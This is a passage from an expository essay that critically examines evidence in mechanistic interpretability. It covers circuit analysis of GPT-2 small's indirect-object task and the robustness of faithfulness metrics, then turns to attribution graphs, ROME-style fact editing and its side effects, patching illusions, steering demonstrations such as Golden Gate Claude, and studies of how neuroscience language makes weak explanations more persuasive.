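Most circuit research is now on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and its components read these lists and add to them in sequence. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers, ordinary layers of neurons, process each token separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers usually treat the heads and MLP layers as the nodes of a graph, with an edge from each node to every later node that can read its output.

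Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. To find which attention heads mattered, they ran the model on such a sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then copied one head's activation from the second run into the first. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the answer depended on that head's output.

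Path patching is a refinement of activation patching that changes an attention head's output only along chosen routes, so it also shows which later components use that output. The researchers began with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

To test a whole circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and check whether the circuit still does the task. Later components take the removed components' outputs as input, so researchers have to replace each output with zero, the component's average activation over many sentences, or its activation on one other sentence.

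Some programs automate the search for circuits. One of them, ACDC, goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit, and a person then has to work out what each part does and name it.

### Mary and John

GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Wang and colleagues measured the strength of this preference by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

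"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that GPT-2 small finds all the names in a sentence, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. The paper's circuit for this has 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Role in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at each word, which word came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
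| Induction heads | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

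These names are now so standard that GPT-5 took many of them from the literature in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

The evidence for the heads' labels varies. It is good for the name movers, which raised a name's score more when they gave it more attention. When the researchers simulated a head that attended to a single name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to signal a position.

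"Interpretability in the Wild" also used its circuit diagram to make a prediction that could have failed. If the model drops names that occur twice, a second mention of Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. The researchers wrote passages that introduce John and Mary, remark that Mary had a good day, and stop just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary sentences. An extra mention of John, which should do no harm, gave 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads treat the second "Mary" in a way their account doesn't cover.

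### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, one of which is faithfulness, meaning that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. To test this, they kept the 26 heads at the token positions where the diagram places them and replaced every other head's activation with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

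"Interpretability in the Wild" reported that a circuit of 26 attention heads recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's performance at identifying the indirect object of a sentence. But the test did not remove any MLP layers, so the 87% belongs to the heads and all the MLP layers together. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the diagram of heads omits components that the task requires.

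A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. A diagram of one would be perfectly faithful but would miss half the mechanism. To detect this, researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and check whether the circuit and the model still perform alike. In this example, if they remove everything in the diagram, the circuit has no parts left, but the model still does the task using the other circuit.

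Something like this happened in GPT-2 small when the researchers removed all the name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. That is how they found the backup name movers, which they added to the circuit. The completed circuit behaved like the full model when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.

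A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. The test for each head was whether it would matter once some set of other heads was removed. Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

They also compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it would look slightly better than theirs if judged by faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the search for damaging sets found about equally large failures in both circuits.

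### How the method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seven earlier studies each used a different removal method. They then tested the Mary-and-John circuit with several of these methods. Removing single edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Substituting activations from one other sentence instead of an average lowered it, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Removing heads at every token position, instead of only at positions outside the diagram, also lowered it.

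The edge-based test that respected token positions most closely matches what the diagram claims, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does, whereas a faithful copy would prefer it equally strongly. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

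The score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three sentences are 6, 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4.5, 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 81%, while averaging the percentages for each sentence (75%, 75% and 200%) gives 117%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score for their circuit too.

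The scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and were consistently higher when the subject's name came first. The circuit thus matches the model on average but not on many single sentences, so one correct completion is weak evidence of how it will do on the next sentence.

Some of these choices have a right answer, since a circuit drawn as edges should be tested as edges, but others depend on the question. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so the correct circuit is also known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary if its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential if the activation is replaced with zero, because that destroys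 the position information.

Similarly, the averages used for GPT-2 small preserve the information that a name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between names. A circuit that also explained why the model outputs a name at all would need more parts.

### Comparisons with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. In the first, the circuit and the full model should each get the higher score on about half the sentences. In the second, the full model's performance should be statistically independent of the performance that remains after the circuit is removed. In the third, deleting any edge of the circuit should matter more than deleting an edge from an irrelevant path added at random.

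Two circuits built into transformers by hand passed all three tests. The Mary-and-John circuit failed all three, as did another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Of two circuits from smaller transformers, one passed two tests and the other passed one. Researchers could delete about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half from the one for years, without making them much less faithful. This is consistent with the earlier finding that every head contributes, because a head can matter even if some of its connections don't.

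The first test is so strict that a circuit reaching 99% of the model's score on every sentence would fail it, because the model would score higher every time. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The Mary-and-John circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

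In one test, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model did when the researchers replaced the removed activations with those from a similar sentence. The effect disappeared when they substituted zeros, so it probably reflects the method more than the circuit. This suggests caution about measuring the damage from removing a circuit.

### Diagrams whose explanations narrowed

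GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions once it has identified the correct answer. The researchers chose six topics on which it does well. Of its 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 together recovered most of its performance on those questions.

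Among these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. The researchers suspected that the heads find the letter by its place in the list, such as "third item". If so, the labels should not matter. They simplified the heads' attention to three dimensions, which did not reduce performance on ordinary questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

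Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads rely partly on a general representation of position in a list and partly on something specific to A, B, C and D. They described the heads with a short program, but warned that variable names such as "item_nums" were correct only to a first approximation and that they had not validated every part of their circuit diagram. Hypotheses drawn from diagrams should be published with caveats like these, though the neat program is easier to remember than the warning.

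Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe another case, in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn group operations. (A group is a set of things that combine by fixed rules, such as the ways of shuffling five cards, where one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle.) A third study found that each explanation was partly right. The first two had used different experimental methods, so their results could not be compared directly, and readers of either one had little way of knowing what it had missed.

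### Many circuits for one behaviour

More careful work might not have led to a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

The researchers found 85 different circuits that each did the task perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

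Two circuit diagrams can predict the same behaviour but describe different computations inside the model. For example, one way to compute XOR is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. The two procedures always give the same answer, but when A and B are both true, both intermediate results are true in the first procedure and false in the second.

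An intervention may not settle which procedure a network uses. Méloux and colleagues changed the intermediate results in two candidate procedures, made the corresponding changes to the network's activations, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both procedures passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to parts of the network.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. XOR has only four possible inputs, though the researchers added some noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. They acknowledge that language models may differ, but argue,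 reasonably, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task. For example, a model that sees A B C D, some other words and then A B C should answer D. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare words, three times for each of five conditions in each model, and obtained 75 circuits.

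The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences were weak evidence that the models handle rare words by a different mechanism. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models still worked when the researchers swapped internal activations between common and rare words. Repeated runs on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the circuit search.

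A test that never finds a difference would have given the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers known to use different components for two rules. Their method detected the difference. A smaller experiment on grammar agreed with the copying results. The researchers did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the evidence supports the title's "one mechanism" only for heads, layers and the connections between them.

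The study leaves some claims intact and weakens others. If many circuits do the same job, the general claim that a model copies by finding an earlier match can be correct whichever circuit a researcher drew. The claim that one particular set of edges is the mechanism is much weaker. Finding interchangeable circuits also does not show which of several procedures a network follows, which was the harder problem in the XOR networks.

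Many studies score a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections in place, even those that the search deleted. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Miller and colleagues, using a different measure on the Mary-and-John circuit, found that keeping only the selected connections gave the higher score. Readers therefore can't apply a simple correction to published scores.

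Whether any of this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any of several explanations that let them do it. (Researchers used a similar defence in a dispute about patching subspaces, small sets of directions within a layer.) But a diagram with arrows usually suggests the stronger claim that the network works this way and not another.

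### Attribution graphs

In the diagrams so far, each box represents a whole head or layer, which may do several unrelated things. By 2024, some researchers were drawing circuits from features instead, and in 2025 Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a new way to do this. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the layers using a few active features at a time. It then runs this "replacement model" on one prompt, calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draws the result as an attribution graph. Anthropic developed the method on an 18-layer language model.

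The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so the graph also contains "error nodes" for what it gets wrong. Suppose a feature receives a total input of 5, of which one earlier feature contributes 3, another 0.8 and an error node 1.2. Features that a person can try to label then account for 76% of that input. The other 24% also affects the answer, but nobody has explained what it represents.

The published software, *circuit-tracer*, lets users annotate the graph in a web browser. They can also test an arrow by setting features to chosen values and checking whether the model's output changes as the graph implies. The labels on the boxes need separate tests, because a label that is too broad or too narrow, like many that Huang and colleagues found, would lead readers to misinterpret even a correct arrow.

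The researchers who developed the method estimated that its graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and said that the examples they highlighted were success cases. Anthropic also told general readers that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

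The researchers estimated that they got a satisfying graph for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If interventions support it, a successful case can show that a certain kind of computation occurs in the model, but not how often, because the researchers didn't choose the cases to be typical. The other three quarters of prompts might involve the same kinds of computation or quite different ones. "Satisfying" also describes the researchers' reaction, and a graph can satisfy its readers and still be wrong. A faithfulness score for every prompt, including the failures, would be more informative than this estimate.

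Each graph also describes a single prompt. To claim, for example, that a model generally plans ahead or recalls facts in two steps, researchers would need to find the same pattern across many prompts, chosen before they saw the graphs. The large differences between sentences in the Mary-and-John circuit suggest that a pattern found in one prompt may not hold in others.

Outside researchers can now check the method more easily. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs on popular models with public weights, and a website for exploring them on Neuronpedia. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme led that project, so the release is not an independent check. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closer, since it applies the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood. The graph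 can then be compared with a known answer, as with the transformers built from known programs, but most of the prompts people want to understand have no known answer.

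## What does a successful edit or steering demonstration prove?

Researchers can test an arrow in a circuit diagram by changing something inside the model and watching the output. Such a change can also persuade people without a diagram. If someone alters a few weights in a chatbot and it starts placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, those weights seem to have held the tower's location. This is better evidence than a list of top-activating examples because it shows that changing one thing changes another, while the list shows only that a unit is active when a concept is present.

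How much a successful edit or steering demonstration proves depends on the claim. It may show only that researchers can change the model's behaviour by intervening at a particular place. It doesn't follow that the model stores the relevant fact or concept there, which is a stronger claim, or that the model relies on that place when nobody is interfering.

### Finding a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where language models store facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that restores information instead of removing it. They first run the model on an ordinary prompt, then run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually makes the model lose the correct answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run, but copy the model's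 internal state from the first run into one layer at one token and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise lowers that probability to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.47, the tracing effect would be (0.47 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.51.

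Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found strong effects in two places. One was just before the answer, where any model must have the information ready. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the MLP layers accounted for most of the effect. The researchers proposed that these layers look facts up by taking in a representation of the subject and outputting what the model has learned about it, and that attention heads later copy the relevant part to the end of the sentence.

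### Changing the fact

To test this idea, they developed an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). Each MLP layer ends with a grid of weights, W, that turns its neurons' activations into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the activations are a key, k, and the output is a value, v.

For the Eiffel Tower, the program gets the key by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of the name over a few dozen short random texts. It then searches for a value that makes "Rome" a likely answer to a prompt about the tower's location, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a". The new grid is

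W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is a column of numbers chosen so that W′k = v. The added part is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. C records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other entries in the table.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the tower's key is (1, 0) and C has no effect. A subject whose key is (0, 1) keeps its old output, while a subject whose key is (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the tower's change. An edit can therefore also change the outputs for subjects that the model represents similarly.

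### What Meng and colleagues concluded

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then prompted it with the start of a sentence about travelling there from Berlin. The model described a train journey to Rome. Given another opening, it placed the tower right across from the Vatican. They wrote that the text "strikingly reflects knowledge of the edited fact", since neither passage simply repeats the inserted sentence.

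"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" went beyond this example with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with test prompts for each. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one 99.9% of the time for the original prompt and 99.1% of the time for rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects that should not change, such as the Louvre, the correct answer stayed ahead 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact, scored 96.6% on rephrased prompts but only 10.3% on similar subjects. ROME clearly outperformed competing methods on these measures.

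On the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the researchers also claimed that factual knowledge "corresponds to a localized computation that can be directly edited". In the paper, they compared edits at different layers of GPT-2 XL and found that edits around the 18th layer, within the range that tracing had highlighted, carried over best to rephrased prompts. They took this as a sign that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

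### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts how well an edit works on each fact. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to overwrite there than a fact with a weak one. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Their rewrite score is the fraction of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that an edit achieves. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.95.

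The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit.

Causal tracing results correlated poorly with edit success partly because ROME edits worked at nearly every layer. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against causal tracing, but the high scores also undermine using edits to confirm where a fact is stored, since an edit that succeeds at almost any layer cannot single out one.

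Hase and colleagues got similar results with rephrased prompts, similar subjects and other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing helped most when they edited the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which closely imitates the tracing procedure, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues allow that causal tracing may correctly show where information about a fact is present during ordinary processing, even if an edit at another layer overrides it. They summarize this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Many studies had confirmed a location by intervening there and watching the behaviour change, but Hase and colleagues point out that this test does not show whether intervening elsewhere would work as well. Their evidence comes from short factual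 prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Do the implied facts change?

A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also know that the famous tower in Paris was gone. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of such inferences, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model still completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with the Colosseum, and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model said French whenever the prompt contained his name, but Spanish for "the founder of Amazon".

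These few chosen examples show that such failures occur but not how often. Meng and colleagues had also warned about part of the problem, stating that ROME's edits work in one direction, so a model needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

A systematic test came from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a benchmark of 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts that should change as a result and facts that should not. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the questions check whether:

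- Prince is now the brother's sibling too
- the model can give the profession of Prince's sibling
- the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, have changed
- the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson"
- his sister Tyka is still his sister
- his mother is still the same person

Cohen and colleagues tested three popular editing methods on five models. The methods usually inserted the fact but did poorly on most of these criteria. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, reports that models did worst on questions that combined the edited fact with another fact, and that results fell further with more reasoning steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead treats logical consequences, such as the brother's new sibling, as the hardest category.

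Writing the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best scores on the benchmark, though they still left much room for improvement. Models' difficulty drawing inferences therefore does not fully explain the poor results of weight edits. Meng and colleagues had distinguished knowing a fact from merely saying it, and took success on rephrased prompts as a sign of knowing. Under the stricter test of whether the model also updates implied facts, the edits look more like a change to how it continues text about one name.

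### Does the edit change anything else?

An edit can also change a model's answers about unrelated facts. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of GPT-2 edited with the ROME method to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

CounterFact's tests miss this because their prompts about similar subjects never mention the edited subject. The researchers therefore put the inserted statement before each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the share of prompts on which GPT-J still preferred the correct answer, which is French in this example.

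| Version of GPT-J | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that begin with the inserted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning limited to one layer | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT, ROME's successor | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also does worse on the new prompts, probably because it tends to repeat an answer it has just read, but the gap between it and ROME grows from 4 points to 30. In GPT-2 XL, ROME fell from 76% to 14% on the same test, while the unedited model fell from 78% to 52%. ROME's edits to GPT-J also shifted the probabilities across all possible next words about five times as much when the prompt began with the inserted statement. Limited fine-tuning had fewer side effects but carried over less well to rephrased prompts.

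*But is it really in Rome* reports that ROME can make about 10 edits before the model's performance degrades. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, and its developers reported thousands of simultaneous edits without such degradation. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, so their results don't show how MEMIT's side effects add up.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

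Hase and colleagues' result leaves open why changing a layer would so reliably change a fact if the layer does not hold it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation based on activation patching along a single direction. Researchers replace only the layer's value along one direction v, rather than its whole activation. If a and b are the layer's activations on two prompts, patching from the first into the second gives b + (v·a − v·b)v. If the answer changes as expected, it seems natural to conclude that the model represents the difference between the prompts along v.

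The illusion needs two directions. The first has a different activation on each prompt but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that its activation is about the same on both prompts. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum can, because the patch also carries the difference in the first direction into the second.

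Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden neurons have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. Since the second activation is always 0, the network normally uses only the third neuron. Suppose the input is 1, and researchers patch from a run with the input 5 along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The patch adds 2 to each of those neurons, so the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the patch did not change the third neuron.

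MLP layers in real transformers have many ignored directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues studied the Mary-and-John task in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They used optimization to find the direction that, when patched, best made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They measured success by how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the model had no preference on average.

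Patching along this direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, although replacing the layer's entire activation did not reduce it (−8%). When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no direct effect on the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, which carries information between layers and is where the circuit suggests the position information should be, reduced the preference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% after the same removal. This comparison is a useful test because a direction the model uses should keep most of its effect after the removal.

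Makelov and colleagues also show that patching activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. ROME could therefore make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the tower's location. That would explain why edits worked at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

### The reply to the illusion

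Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which Geiger had helped develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the examples with advancing the field.

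A footnote by Makelov and colleagues lends the first objection some support. In the toy network, the labels "ignored", "dormant" and "used" depend on how one describes the hidden layer. Rotating the axes can make the supposedly illusory direction take over the role of the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. They also mention that a layer might contain two pathways that carry the same information and normally cancel out, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer along a route would be built that way.

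The dispute is partly over what should count as the model's own representation, and more patching is unlikely to settle that. Either way, most of the patch's effect in the Mary-and-John task came from pairing a dormant direction with one that doesn't affect the output, and the changed answers alone don't show this.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steering demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic let the public talk to for a day in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. In their experiments, the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model generated text. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that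 it was the bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

This is good evidence that the feature can be used to steer the model's output. It is also better evidence for the label than either half of the experiment alone, because the inputs that activate the feature and the text it produces are about the same thing. Paulo and colleagues scored labels by a feature's effect on the output and found that the inputs and the text are often about different things.

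The demonstration is weaker evidence about normal use. Ordinary text never pushes the feature to ten times its maximum, and a network can behave quite differently at such values, as Geirhos and colleagues showed by building units that did so. At normal strength, answers about San Francisco might depend only a little on this feature and mostly on others. The steered model also brought up the bridge where it was irrelevant, so the control was far from precise. Anthropic showed one memorable feature out of millions, which isn't enough to tell how many others would work equally well for steering.

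### Steering compared with prompting

Anyone can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge by asking it to. A steering method is useful for control only if it beats such simple alternatives, and *AxBench* (2025) tested this for many concepts in Google's Gemma models. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. The benchmark combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, while a zero on any of them gives a total of zero. An answer that constantly mentions the bridge but ignores the question would therefore score zero.

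By this measure, prompting steered best, fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. For recognizing a concept in text, the best method was a simple direction, calculated by averaging the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal. It used a supervised procedure to choose and label autoencoder features, which then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. A version of the procedure that used only its interpretability-based parts also picked features that were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. So some autoencoder features are good for steering, and at least some of *AxBench*'s poor scores came from choosing the wrong ones. But prompting had beaten fine-tuning in *AxBench*, so the features may still fall short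 of prompting.

Steering can also fail on individual inputs even when its average effect is good, because its effects vary so much between inputs. Suppose steering raises a score by 1 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30. The average gain is 0.4, and a demonstration with three randomly chosen prompts has about a one in three chance of showing only successes (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

### Evidence for storage and normal use

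To show that a steering direction reliably controls a model's behavior, researchers can test it on many prompts chosen in advance, report the side effects, and compare it with prompting and with a random direction of the same strength. The random comparison matters because an edit can succeed with directions that are only partly learned, as Korznikov and colleagues found with their soft-frozen autoencoder.

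The claim that a model stores a fact in a particular place also requires that the same edit fail, or at least do worse, in other places. ROME's results on GPT-J do not meet this condition, even though nearly all the edits worked. A model may keep a fact in several places at once, and editing one of them can still be the best available way to change what the model writes.

To show how a model works in normal use, an intervention has to keep activations within the range the model produces by itself. Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another ordinary prompt usually does this. Replacing the value along a direction that combines several neurons may not. The illusory patch in the toy network used only ordinary values along its direction, but still produced a combination of activations that no input would.

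Deleting the unit is a further test. If the behaviour gets worse and unrelated behaviour does not, the model probably relies on the unit. If nothing changes, the model may still use the unit when it is intact, since other parts can compensate for its loss, as the backup heads did when the name mover heads in GPT-2 small were deleted.

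## Do neuroscience language and brain images make weak explanations convincing?

Interventions and baselines can show whether an explanation fits a network, but a reader who sees only the finished explanation has to judge it by other signs. Leavitt and Morcos warned that a good graphic can make such a reader feel they understand. More than a decade earlier, psychologists had tested a similar worry about brain research, which also comes with striking pictures and technical language. One study added irrelevant sentences about the brain to explanations, and another added brain images to news articles. Both found that the additions impressed people. Later accounts often ran the two together, but the effect of the words has held up in most replications, while the effect of the pictures has nearly vanished. (Whether either result carries over to explanations of AI systems is a separate question.)

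### Irrelevant sentences about the brain

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues had people read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and rate how satisfying they found the explanation on a scale from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. If half the population knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, someone who knows it might guess that 80% do.

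The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves, which only repeats the finding. The researchers also wrote a version of each explanation which added that, according to brain scans, the curse of knowledge happens because of frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This addition is the same for both explanations, so it can't make one better than the other. Knowing which part of the brain is active during a mistake also doesn't explain why people make it.

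The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. The students were more attracted to the neuroscience than the novices were, so their course had not protected them, though 22 people is a small sample. The experts did not rate the bad explanations higher for mentioning the brain, and they found the good explanations less satisfying when the irrelevant sentence was added.

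### Do the words still matter when length is equal?

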